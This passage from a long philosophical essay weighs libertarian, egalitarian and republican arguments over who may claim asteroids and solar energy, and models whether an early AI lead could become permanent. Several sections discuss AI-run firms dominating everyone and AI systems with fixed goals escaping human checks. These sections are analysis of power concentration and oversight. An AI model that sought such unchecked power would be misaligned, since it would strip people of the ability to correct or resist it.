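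Nozick objected that Rawls treated goods as if they had fallen from heaven like manna, when people had made them. This objection doesn't apply to asteroids, which nobody made. Beitz distinguished resources from talents, which are part of the people who have them. Resources are there until somebody takes them, so he thought the taker must justify taking them to others who could have used them. A libertarian who rejects the original position as a way of setting wages therefore has less reason to reject it for asteroids, though Feser would still deny that the first taker owes anyone a justification.

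### Rawls on institutions and territory

Rawls replied in 1999 that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. His examples were Japan, which had prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which had struggled despite having many. He thought almost any country had enough resources to govern itself well. In his view, richer peoples must help those that cannot yet support decent institutions, but this *duty of assistance* ends once they can.

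Rawls thought redistribution beyond that point would be unfair. In one of his examples, two countries start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls saw no reason to tax the first country to benefit the second, because each had made its own choice.

The political theorist Chris Armstrong (2021) disputes the inference that if institutions explain most of a country's wealth, unequal resources raise no question of justice. The inference is weak because an extra oilfield could still make a well-governed poor country better off.

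Rawls's reply is weaker still in space. He gave each people control of its territory because land tends to deteriorate unless somebody is responsible for it and bears the loss if it is neglected. No people lives on an asteroid, and the platinum there will not deteriorate. A Rawlsian could answer that good institutions produced the rockets and the AI, so a country that chose leisure cannot complain. But the pastoral country in Rawls's example keeps all its own land. If its neighbour had also fenced off a common that both could have used, the pastoral country would have lost something it never chose to give up.

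Another part of Rawls's view still counts against sharing, because his representatives want only what their peoples need for just institutions, and no people needs an asteroid for that. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), the philosopher Thomas Pogge answered that representatives who cared even slightly about living standards above this minimum would agree to share some resource wealth, because extra income matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. Rawls had to assume that they did not care at all, which is hard to reconcile with his account of individuals in the original position, who always prefer more means to fewer.

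### Pogge's resources dividend

Pogge proposed an alternative, the *global resources dividend*. Each government would keep control of the resources in its territory but would owe a charge on whatever it chose to extract. Saudi Arabia, for example, would pay nothing for oil it left in the ground but would pay for every barrel it pumped, and would pass much of that cost on to buyers. In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, Pogge compares the stake of the world's poor to preferred stock, which pays its holders but gives them no say in how the company is run.

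Pogge suggested raising up to 1 per cent of world income, which was about $270 billion in 1994 and $450 billion in 2005. In 1994, when oil cost about $18 a barrel, a charge of $2 a barrel would have raised a sixth of the total and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. Using World Bank figures, he estimated that bringing everyone up to a poverty line of $2 a day would take about $330 billion a year. The 2005 sum would have covered this if it had reached the people below that line. Pogge would give the money to governments that used it well and bypass corrupt ones, for instance by paying poor people directly. If a country refused to contribute, the others would recover the money through duties on its exports.

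Pogge tries to justify the dividend without relying on a duty to be generous. Suppose we discovered very poor people on Venus. He grants that if we ignored them, we would fail in a duty to help but would not be harming them, since we had no part in their poverty. He thinks that rich countries do have a part in poverty on Earth, for three reasons:

- They shape and enforce the rules of the world economy, including one that lets whoever holds power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name.
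- They use far more than their share of the world's resources and do not compensate the people who go without. They pay for imported oil, but mostly to other rich people.
- Their advantage grew out of a history of conquest, colonisation and slavery.

Like Steiner's appeal to redress, this argument suits a libertarian audience.

The complaint about resources bears most directly on space. Pogge reads Locke as permitting unequal holdings only if everyone is better off than anyone would be with proportional shares. Locke believed that a day labourer in England lived better than a king in America. Pogge replies that this condition was plainly not met for the poorest fifth of humanity, who had about $100 each a year in the early 2000s. He attributes the same condition to Nozick, but Nozick's baseline was much lower. Some very poor people may fall below even that baseline, in which case they would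 be owed compensation on Nozick's view. But Nozick could deny that an asteroid miner owes it, because the miner's claim did not make them poor.

A mine on an asteroid might harm nobody directly. A poor country that exports platinum could lose income, but Nozick does not count losses from competition. Pogge's argument applies better to the governments that write the rules than to the miner. If they enforced permanent, untaxed titles in space when a workable charge could have ended severe poverty, they would be maintaining an avoidable harm. A libertarian could answer that the governments had merely declined to help. The two sides would then disagree about whether enforcing a title against people who never agreed to it counts as doing something to them. Van der Vossen's hair example suggests that it need not.

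Even if Pogge is right, the dividend would go to poor people rather than to countries without rockets. Poor people in India, which has landed a spacecraft on the Moon, would qualify, and Belgium would receive nothing. *Allowing the Poor to Share the Earth* (Pogge 2011) describes the dividend as a modest and widely acceptable step, in contrast to Steiner's fund, which Steiner presents as fully just. Rawls granted that such a scheme might differ little from his duty of assistance if it stopped at a fixed target. Pogge expected that a small charge might have to continue after severe poverty had ended, to stop it from returning.

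### A right to enough, or to something more

The philosopher Mathias Risse defends a claim based on need. He argues that humanity owns the earth in common, because nobody made it and everyone needs it to live. This is like an old village common, where every villager may graze animals but nobody has a separate portion to sell. On his view, nobody has a right to an equal share, and private property is acceptable as long as everybody can still meet their basic needs.

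One reason to stop short of equal shares is that they are hard to value, a problem Vallentyne's auction price does not fully solve. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown accepts that equal shares are neither workable nor persuasive unless bundles of resources can be compared, but he argues that his own theory can provide a way to compare them. Risse's view requires only a judgement about whether people can meet their needs, not a complete set of prices.

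His argument supports only a small claim in space. People need somewhere to live and grow food, but they have always lived without resources from asteroids. Common ownership would protect settlers who depended on lunar ice, and could protect people on Earth if they came to rely on power from orbit. But it would let a company keep most of what it mined. Luper-Foy (1992) defends a larger claim in *Justice and Natural Resources*. He argues that everyone, including future generations, has a right to an equitable share of the benefits of the world's natural resources, and that this right follows from libertarian premises as well as from Rawls's.

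Armstrong doubts that egalitarians should divide natural resources separately, and would have them consider resources together with the other things that affect how well people's lives go, such as education and capital. In *Natural Resources*, he challenges the idea that everyone is born with a right to a share of a "common treasury". Suppose two countries have equal populations. The first has natural resources worth 30 and other advantages worth 170, while the second has resources worth 50 and other advantages worth 20. To equalise resources, the second country would have to give the first 10. The richer country's total would rise from 200 to 210, and the poorer country's would fall from 70 to 60.

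This is a good reason for an egalitarian not to insist on equal shares of the asteroids. Someone who followed Armstrong might spend all the revenue from space on the poorest countries and tax AI companies' profits for the same purpose. But libertarians, unlike egalitarians, have a reason to treat natural resources differently from other wealth, because a company can claim to have made its AI systems but not an asteroid. A justification addressed to libertarians therefore has to keep the distinction between natural resources and other wealth, which Armstrong wants to give up.

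### Three meanings of common heritage

The phrase "common heritage of mankind" in the Moon Agreement could express any of several moral ideas. Suppose a company wants to mine a lunar crater and expects a profit of 1,000.

On one reading, humanity owns the ice *jointly*, as a couple might own a house that neither can sell without the other's consent. Every country then has a veto. This gives the most power to countries without rockets, but if 190 of them each demanded 10 for their consent, their demands would total 1,900 and the mine would never open. Cohen pointed out that if people jointly owned the whole world, nobody could do anything without everyone else's permission, and owning oneself would be worth very little. That objection is less serious in space, because people can live freely on Earth without permission to mine the Moon, but countries could still hold out for more.

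On a second reading, the present generation holds the ice in *trust* for others, including people not yet born. A trustee could let the company mine the crater, but would have to leave the beneficiaries something of similar value, perhaps half the ice or an investment fund. No single country could block the mine. Trusteeship suits exhaustible resources because it prevents one generation from using up everything. Its weakness is that the beneficiaries depend on the trustee's honesty, and the unborn cannot object.

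The third reading requires only *shared benefits*. Companies may mine for profit under a licence, and some of the gain goes to everyone else. O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, argues for applying the Moon Agreement this way, following the 1990s revision of the seabed mining rules. An operator would get priority rights over a limited area for a limited time and own whatever it removed. No international state-run company would compete with it. Fees would cover the regulator's costs, and member states would decide later whether to charge more and how to spend the money. O'Brien admits that this postpones the hardest question. If member states never agreed to charge more, people in Ethiopia might benefit from safer mining and shared information but would receive no money.

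Some rich countries also support sharing. According to The Space Review's *Space mining*, in a United Nations working group set up in 2021, Norway and Austria have looked to the seabed rules as a model, and Belgium wants guarantees that profits and benefits will be shared fairly. Ethiopia stresses equality among states, while the United States sees no need for a comprehensive international framework. A right-libertarian should find shared benefits the easiest of the three readings to accept, because it lets the company go ahead without anyone's consent and keep most of what it earns.

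### Ownership, risk and national responsibility

Libertarians object that humanity cannot charge for an asteroid it never owned. This is a strong objection to joint ownership, which presupposes that humanity owned such resources from the start. A charge does not require prior ownership if it is a condition of gaining title, as Otsuka suggested for land taken from nature. Pogge likewise says his dividend does not require us to regard resources as humanity's common property, to be shared equally. But he weakens this reply by describing the poor as owners of an "inalienable stake" in resources, which libertarians will reject for the same reason they reject joint ownership. He would do better to rely on his description of the dividend as a modern Lockean proviso, under which people may use as much as they like if they share some of the benefit.

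A second objection is that those who took the risk should keep the gain. The Space Review replies that taxation does not stifle innovation, but whether it does depends on the tax. Suppose a company sends out ten missions at a cost of 100 each. Nine fail, and the tenth brings back metal worth 2,000. The successful mission makes a profit of 1,900, but the company makes only 1,000 overall. A 60 per cent tax on the successful mission's profit would take 1,140 and leave the company with a loss of 140. If the company could first deduct the cost of the failed missions, the same rate would take 600 and leave it with 400. The objection therefore supports letting companies deduct failed missions, but it does not rule out every tax.

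Public money also reduced the risk in SpaceX's case. NASA awarded the company $278 million in 2006 and $1.6 billion in 2008, and several larger government contracts followed. A defender of SpaceX could say that the government was buying a service and got what it paid for. And if these contracts give anyone a claim to the company's gains, they give it to American taxpayers, who paid for them, rather than to people in Ethiopia.

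The British philosopher David Miller objects on nationalist grounds that nations are responsible for the results of their own decisions, so some inequality between them is just. He also thinks that a nation can gain a special claim to land that it has improved and that has come to matter in its history. Miller accepts that everyone has a claim to a basic minimum, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nationalists like him do not oppose all ideas of global justice. They deny that the rules for sharing wealth among fellow citizens must also hold between countries.

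Responsibility is a good reason to let a country keep what it earned from its own factories and research, but a weaker reason to let it take everything outside its borders, because other countries never decided to give that up. Some of them also never had a real choice about whether to develop rockets or AI, partly because of the history of conquest that Pogge relies on.

Miller's point about land currently gives no nation a special claim to anything in space, since no nation has improved an asteroid or attached any history to it. But after several generations on Mars, settlers would have built towns and buried their dead there, and they might reasonably think of themselves as a people with a territory. Rawls's and Miller's arguments would then begin to support them against claims from Earth. A charge would be much easier to justify to those settlers if governments had adopted it before anyone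 settled there than if they imposed it later.

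## Limits to prevent permanent domination

Governments can collect a charge only from a claimant they are strong enough to compel. A company that held most of the energy and material within reach might be too strong for any government to compel. This suggests a different objection to very large claims, based on the power they create, that would apply even if everyone grew richer.

Suppose again that shared or staged access to the asteroids would bring everyone to 180 units. This time, one owner claims all the asteroids and manages them so well that trade with it brings everyone to 200. Nozick's proviso permits the claim, even in its stringent form, and nobody is worse off than under shared access, which is Cohen's comparison. But people now depend on one owner for much of what they live on, and it can cut off any of them at will. Philosophers in the *republican* tradition, which goes back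 to ancient Rome, think this power makes people less free even if the owner never uses it.

### Freedom under a kind owner

A Roman slave with an easy-going master might do as he pleased all day, but only while the master allowed it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) bases his account of freedom on the contrast between this slave and a free citizen. He holds that someone *dominates* you in a choice if they can interfere in it at will, whether or not they ever do. They might interfere by removing or penalizing one of your options, or by deceiving you about it.

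Pettit is mainly concerned with the *basic liberties*, choices such as where to live, what to say and whom to work for, which matter to a good life and which everyone can exercise at the same time. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. If an employer could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time, Pettit thinks the staff still lack liberty, because they speak by the employer's permission.

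The scientist and minister Joseph Priestley made a similar complaint on behalf of the American colonies in 1769. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, he argued that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last. A company that sold electricity from orbit at a penny a unit would have much the same power over its customers if nobody else could supply them.

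The political theorist Frank Lovett set out more exact conditions in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). He held that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone more powerful has arbitrary power over them. They are more dependent the harder it is for them to leave, and power is arbitrary if no effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Lovett later dropped the requirement of unequal power, because two equally skilled gunslingers can each have the other at their mercy. Two rival owners of the asteroids might likewise dominate each other, as well as everyone else.

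The single owner in the example seems to meet all of Lovett's original conditions. Anyone who stopped trading with it would fall from 200 units to 100, the level before the asteroids came into use. If the owner had been less productive and raised people only to 120, they would lose only 20 by leaving. So the richer the owner makes people, the more they depend on it. They might not even be able to return to 100, since power stations on Earth would close if they could not compete with cheap energy from space.

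The imbalance of power could be enormous. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the energy available in the solar system at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. An owner that captured a millionth of that energy would have a thousand times Earth's sunlight, and could lose all its customers on a continent with little effect on its position.

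It is less obvious whether the owner's power is arbitrary. Lovett would say that a published price list enforced by independent courts reduces domination, even if the owner wrote the list to suit itself. He once allowed that apartheid might have ceased to be domination, though not oppression, if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. Pettit's stricter view requires that the people subject to the power share control of it. *What is arbitrary power?* (Arnold and Harris 2017) defends Pettit's earlier view that something must force whoever holds the power to serve those people's interests. But on all of these views, someone must be able to make the owner comply, and no court may be able to do that if the owner has a thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

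A libertarian could object that an owner who stops selling is only keeping its own property and does not interfere with anyone. The philosopher Tom O'Shea noticed a similar problem in medicine, where a patient who can't walk may be at the mercy of whoever could drive them to hospital, though a driver who stays at home has not interfered with them. One answer is that the owner also keeps other people away from the asteroids. As with Vallentyne's apple tree, that wrongs them unless the owner's title is good. But this answer works only if other people could reach the asteroids. If they could not, the complaint has to rest on their need for the owner's supplies, and many libertarians deny that failing to help someone is a way of having power over them.

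### When nobody can leave, compete or revolt

According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny, a critic of the republican view, thinks that an inequality of power is less bad, or not bad at all, if it is brief, covers only part of life or is easy to escape. Tenants, for example, can move, customers can change suppliers, and subjects sometimes overthrow their rulers. A permanent holding of most energy and material would create an inequality that is lasting, covers all of life and is hard to escape.

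A new competitor would need energy and material, and the owner would hold most of both. The owner could undersell the competitor for decades or refuse to supply it at all. Forethought warns that a country or company could use resources in space to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, outgrowing its rivals without military action. The argument from permanence has force only if some early leads would last, which is an empirical question.

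Revolt has worked in the past partly because rulers needed their subjects to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so a general strike or a mutiny could bring a government down. Pettit still relies on strikes to protect people against employers, and on public resistance to protect them against governments. An owner whose machines did the work and the fighting would have much less to fear from either. Forethought thinks that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer needed human labour for their economies or armies.

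### Power that nobody has used

A strict libertarian would answer that power violates nobody's rights until someone uses it. My neighbour could burn my house down, but he does me no wrong unless he tries. But the neighbour already owns his matches, while someone claiming the asteroids is asking other people to accept a new title. Van der Vossen bases the right to appropriate on people's interest in pursuing their own projects, and that interest counts against a title that would let everyone else pursue theirs only with the owner's permission. A republican can therefore oppose the title without accusing the owner of violating any right. This argument will not persuade a follower of Rothbard, who thinks that labour creates a title regardless of other people's interests.

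The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a subtler objection. They think the probability that a master will interfere can explain what is wrong with having one. A slave may be able to speak his mind or stop flattering his master without being punished, but he probably can't do both. He has therefore lost a combination of options, and is less free in the ordinary sense. Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but prefers to live by himself. Pettit's theory seems to imply that the neighbours are unfree, which Kramer found hard to believe because the giant will almost certainly leave them alone.

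Republicans reply that one way to make interference unlikely is to improve the master's character, as the old books of advice to princes tried to do, and another is to reduce his power. They insist on reducing his power, since a slave with a saintly master is still a slave. For an AI-enabled actor, this would mean that a sincere promise of good conduct, or an AI system trained to be kind, could not replace checks that other people control.

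In practice, the two views differ less when an owner is permanent. Suppose an owner has a 1 per cent chance of becoming abusive in any year. The chance that it becomes abusive at some point is about 10 per cent over ten years, 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Carter and Kramer would then have nearly as much reason as Pettit to worry about a permanent owner. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and independent of earlier years. That would be roughly right if managers and heirs kept changing, but wrong if an AI system with fixed goals ran everything, because such a system might be safe or dangerous from the start.

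The views still differ about a permanent owner that will almost certainly never interfere. Republicans object even then, and their main evidence is the intuition about the kind master. Someone who thinks the kind master seems bad only because real slave-owners were dangerous has little reason to agree.

Carter and Kramer's position is also stronger when the question is whether to stop someone from gaining power. Pettit himself distinguishes being in somebody's power now from the possibility that somebody will gain such power, and holds that the possibility should concern us only as far as it is probable. A company that has just begun to claim asteroids does not dominate anyone yet, so a republican who wants to limit its claims in advance has to estimate probabilities too.

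### Whether everyone dominates everyone

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that no possible society can meet Pettit's ideal. Pettit relies on citizens to keep their government in check by being ready to resist it together. But Simpson argues that people who can jointly overpower a government can also overpower any one of their neighbours. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could control a slave by acting together. Even if all three are kind and have no intention of interfering, the slave does what he wants only because they have not turned against him, so Simpson concludes that they dominate him. Everyone lives among people who could combine in this way. Kolodny similarly argues that if domination requires only that others *could* interfere, nobody can escape it.

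Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that people who might combine do not yet have the power to interfere. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could attack her together. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it until each knew what the other wanted and they had a plan, such as where to meet. In a decent society, they would risk exposure just by asking around. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where the white customers dominated a black customer even before anyone told him to leave, because they all knew that if one of them did, the others would back the order up.

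A company with one board and one chain of command is even better organised than the customers in the café, so this reply preserves the case against a single owner. The reply is less reassuring if a rule divides the asteroids among ten owners, whose AI systems might be able to propose and agree on a joint embargo within minutes, with little risk of discovery. Lovett and Pettit concede that people can have good reason to fear a group that could easily organise itself, but they deny that it dominates anyone until it has the means to act. That distinction matters little to customers who must stay on good terms with all ten owners either way. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, suggests that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the question.

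Kolodny's own alternative also counts against a permanent owner. He objects to *subordination*, or ranking below another person. He thinks nobody can rank below a company, since a company isn't a person, but people can rank below the individuals who make its decisions. If those individuals had lasting and inescapable power over everyone else, he would have grounds to object. His objection would be weaker if they regretted their power and never used it, and if nobody deferred to them. It might disappear if an AI system made the decisions with no human in charge, whereas Pettit could still object as long as the system was an agent that could interfere at will.

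### Competition and exit as the remedy

In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), Robert Taylor shares Pettit's ideal but thinks republicans should be much more enthusiastic about markets. Competition restrains the power of buyers and sellers, and perfect competition would remove it. A baker who bullies his customers loses them to the baker next door. In *Exit Left*, Taylor applies the idea to abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians. He wants the state to keep markets open and to give people the information and money they need to leave.

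How much it helps to give customers money to leave a supplier depends on their alternatives. Suppose a company sells power from orbit at 2 a unit and its nearest rival sells it at 3. A customer the company cuts off loses 1 on each unit. If the only alternative is a plant on Earth that charges 20, the customer loses 18. If that plant also cannot supply enough for everyone, some customers will have to go without, and giving them money to leave would mostly push up the plant's prices.

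Taylor's remedy therefore gives little help against an owner who already holds nearly everything, but it supports rules that stop anyone from acquiring that much. A cap on each claimant's share, or a reserve of sites for later arrivals, would keep competition possible. The same reasoning counts against restricting a large claimant that still has real rivals. If several firms could supply the same energy at similar prices, customers could protect themselves by switching suppliers, and a limit would need a different justification.

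### Nozick on risky acts

Someone who rejects the republican idea of freedom may still accept limits on dangerous acts. Nozick discussed these in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he first asked why people should not be free to violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer was that if anyone could break your arm and pay for it, people would live in fear. Many of them would never be attacked, so no attacker would compensate them for their fear, and only a ban could prevent it.

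This brings Nozick close to Pettit, since both worry about people who live at the mercy of others. But Nozick had in mind fear of acts that would violate rights, such as assault. He would not have allowed a ban on owning a great deal merely because customers feared the owner might raise prices.

Some acts, like driving a car, only risk harming someone. Nozick could find no obvious probability at which a risk becomes a violation of rights. A ban on all risks would make ordinary life impossible, but if people could impose any risk as long as they paid for the resulting damage, everyone would live in fear. He proposed that people may forbid some risky acts if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages.

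His example was a man with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. Others may stop him from driving, even though he might never hurt anyone, but only if they compensate him for what he loses, for instance by paying the extra cost of taxis. They owe him this because driving is a normal part of life. Someone who enjoys playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers has no such claim, because banning it doesn't unfairly deny him a normal activity.

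A libertarian who accepted this reasoning could support a preventive limit on claims if it met five conditions:

- On the evidence, the claim would probably lead to serious violations of rights, or the risk would at least be too high to ignore.
- The violations would be grave, threatening people's lives, bodies or basic liberties.
- Nobody could reverse the harm later or make the claimant pay for it.
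- No milder rule would give people adequate protection.
- Those who benefit from the limit would compensate claimants whom it put at a disadvantage.

Nozick did not state the conditions about reversal and milder rules in this form, but they fit his general preference for letting people act and requiring them to compensate for any damage. That policy is sensible only as long as someone can enforce the compensation.

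### A claimant that means no harm

Suppose a company holds 5 per cent of the asteroids within reach and doubles its share every two years, so that in eight years it will hold 80 per cent. It sells energy cheaply, owns no weapons and sincerely promises never to cut anyone off. Governments propose to stop anyone from claiming more than 20 per cent, which the company will reach in four years.

Pettit's theory suits this case in one respect, because people can complain of domination without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. He thinks they may address the complaint to the state, which can change the rules. Nozick's framework also covers innocent people, such as the man with epilepsy, who means no harm.

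How grave the danger is depends on what the company controls. If it mined only platinum, its customers might face high prices but could live without the metal, so the limit would not be justified. Energy and building material are different, because people might come to need them for food, shelter and defence. SpaceX's Starmind network would probably not meet the condition even at its full size, because its 250 gigawatts would be less than a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. Its power would also be easy to reverse on paper, since its licence lasts only 15 years.

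Probability is the hardest condition to meet. The present managers do not want to harm anyone, so the danger comes from their successors, a buyer, a government that seizes the company or a fault in the AI systems that run its machines. Nobody has a reliable estimate of these risks. The figure of 1 per cent a year illustrates how a small risk could build up, but it is not evidence that the risk is that high. A defender of the limit can reasonably treat a lower probability as sufficient when the harm would be graver and more lasting, as people do with nuclear reactors. Even so, a libertarian can fairly ask for more evidence than the observation that power often corrupts.

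Later in the same book, Nozick raised a difficulty that applies to this company. A country may strike first at an enemy that is about to attack, but it may not start a war because a neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. He argued that probability does not explain the difference. You may stop a neighbour that is about to use a device with a 5 per cent chance of conquering you, but not one that is merely growing stronger, even if it has the same chance of conquering you in the end. The growing neighbour would first have to make a further decision to do wrong. Nozick tentatively suggested that people may not forbid an act that is harmless without such a decision, unless the act is part of a plan to do wrong. The peaceful company has no such plan, so the principle seems to protect it.

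Nozick's principle is most convincing when potential victims could still defend themselves after the decision. If the company will soon be too strong for anyone to resist, people who wait for it to decide will have lost their chance. Refusing it title to another asteroid is also much milder than starting a war, and the 20 per cent limit would take nothing the company already has. But a libertarian who thinks the company earns each site by working it would say the limit uses force to keep it from what it would rightfully own. For that libertarian, the principle remains a strong reason to leave an honest company alone, at least until somebody can show that the danger does not depend on a later choice. A serious fault in the company's AI systems might be such a danger, since nobody there would have to decide to do wrong.

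Rules milder than a cap might be enough for now. Governments could require the company to publish its prices, inspect its AI systems or let its titles expire. These rules would work only while somebody could enforce them, which seems likely when the company holds 5 per cent and doubtful when it holds 80. Forethought suggests agreements that would take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, though it presents its proposals as ideas that still need close examination. Such an agreement would not restrict a small claimant at first. Governments might still have to negotiate it soon because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up technological change. Any comparison with milder rules should also include the risk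 that a body strong enough to enforce the limit could itself dominate people.

Nozick's principle of compensation covers what people lose relative to what others may normally do. The cap applies to everyone, so the company has little claim to compensation for the profits it would have made above 20 per cent. If it had spent 300 on machines for sites it can no longer claim, and could sell them for only 100, it would have a much better claim to compensation for the 200 it lost. Governments could avoid most of this cost by announcing the cap before anyone built the machines.

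The cap might also leave everyone else with fewer resources. If people have 180 units each instead of 200, each of them gives up 20 for protection from a possible master. Some would rather have the 20, and a libertarian will ask why they may not make that choice for themselves. But they cannot make it only for themselves, because the company's growing power would also extend to people who prefer the protection.

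## Would an early lead become permanent?

The company with 5 per cent of the asteroids was dangerous mainly because its share would keep doubling while nobody caught up. The length of a lead also matters in Nozick's example of the remote discovery. Nobody has observed an AI-driven economy in space, so the evidence on how long leads would last comes from growth models, the history of earlier technologies and measurements of how quickly AI developers catch up with one another.

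### When the larger economy grows faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative. Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Davidson thinks this could change once machines can do all human work, physical and mental. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

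He represents the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. This amounts to assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units, the rest of the world has 40, and k is 0.001. The leader then begins by growing at 6 per cent a year and the others at 4 per cent.

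| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The others stay about eight years behind the leader. They reach 100 units in year 15, a level the leader passed before year 7. But the gap in output keeps widening because output grows by more each year. The equation gives the leader infinite output before year 17, so it can describe at most a period of acceleration before some limit on materials or technology takes over.

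The leader needs more than half of world output because other countries can trade with one another, and if they do, they grow roughly as one economy. If a country with 25 units of output faces a trading bloc with 75, the same equation shows the country's share falling to 10 per cent within ten years. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson points out that Britain multiplied its share by eight during the industrial revolution, and that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The comparison is weak because Britain went from about 1 per cent to 8, which took a much smaller share of world output from other countries. His other route is easier to believe, since the United States and its allies together already produce just over half.

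Davidson thinks such a bloc could manage without everyone else, even though no country can make advanced chips alone. If cutting off trade reduced everybody's output to a third, the bloc would still have more than half of what remained, and would soon recover if growth were fast enough. Fear of a later split might be a better reason for its members to hold back. If 51 of 100 equal owners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might overcome this fear, and that a single country's government could forbid the split.

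### How quickly others copy

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

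Davidson adds that AI systems would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American system might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firm might keep most of the profit. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips.

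Recent measurements suggest that AI models still spread quickly. Developers publish *open-weight* models for anyone to download, so these models show roughly what an outsider can obtain. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026; an earlier estimate of its own was three months. The lag may be longer on tests that are harder to game. *How far behind are open models?* gives 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. These figures compare released models, so they would miss a lead that a company kept to itself.

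A short lag is reassuring only while growth is slow. If a leader were inventing a hundred times faster than people do now, a product might be obsolete by the time human engineers had taken it apart. Davidson's side can answer that the engineers would have AI systems too, and that copying a finished product should speed up at least as much as inventing one. That is a good answer if the followers' systems are nearly as capable as the leader's, but not if the leader alone has such systems for a year or more.

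### Sunlight and the head start

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so Davidson argues that a country could pull away from the rest by taking resources in space instead of outproducing everyone on Earth.

He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries would see what was happening and might claim shares of their own. But fast growth could produce a lopsided result even if nobody blocked anyone. Suppose two actors build solar collectors in space, and one starts three years before the other. Each doubles its total at a fixed rate until they have used all the available sunlight.

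| Time to double | First actor's final share |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 55% |
| 1 year | 89% |
| 1 month | More than 99.99% |

With monthly doubling, a three-month head start would also give the first actor 89 per cent. This example assumes equal technology, equal starting investment and no agreement to share. It implies that whether the winner takes all depends on how long the head start is relative to the doubling time, so a lead of a few months could be decisive in an economy that doubles monthly but trivial in one that grows much more slowly.

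Davidson's second point holds even without a winner-takes-all outcome. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is ahead, and it claims 90 per cent of the resources in space. Technology eventually reaches its limits and the other countries catch up, but they have only a tenth of the resources. The leading country's claims would have made a temporary advantage permanent, even though it never took a larger share of the resources than its share of world output at the time.

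### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds the possibility "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, which it might get by automating its own research and then buying up most of the world's chips. It would still need factories and machines, and the world's productive capital, worth about $400 trillion, is far too much for any company to buy.

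Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the machines double every month, the company ends with $512 trillion, more than everyone else. If they double once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AI can do all human work, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. He later added that the company's AI might improve a lot before the nine months began, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

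A company has one advantage over a country: its managers can refuse sales that would help rivals, while a country's firms compete to make those sales. But a company is also subject to a government, which Davidson expects to have strong security reasons to intervene, since industrial capacity on this scale could become military power. The case for limiting companies therefore depends partly on whether governments would intervene in time anyway.

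### RAND's four thousand simulations

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tested these ideas in a model for RAND, an American research organisation. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in time. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. Some versions also track a gap in other capital.

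In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, then

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

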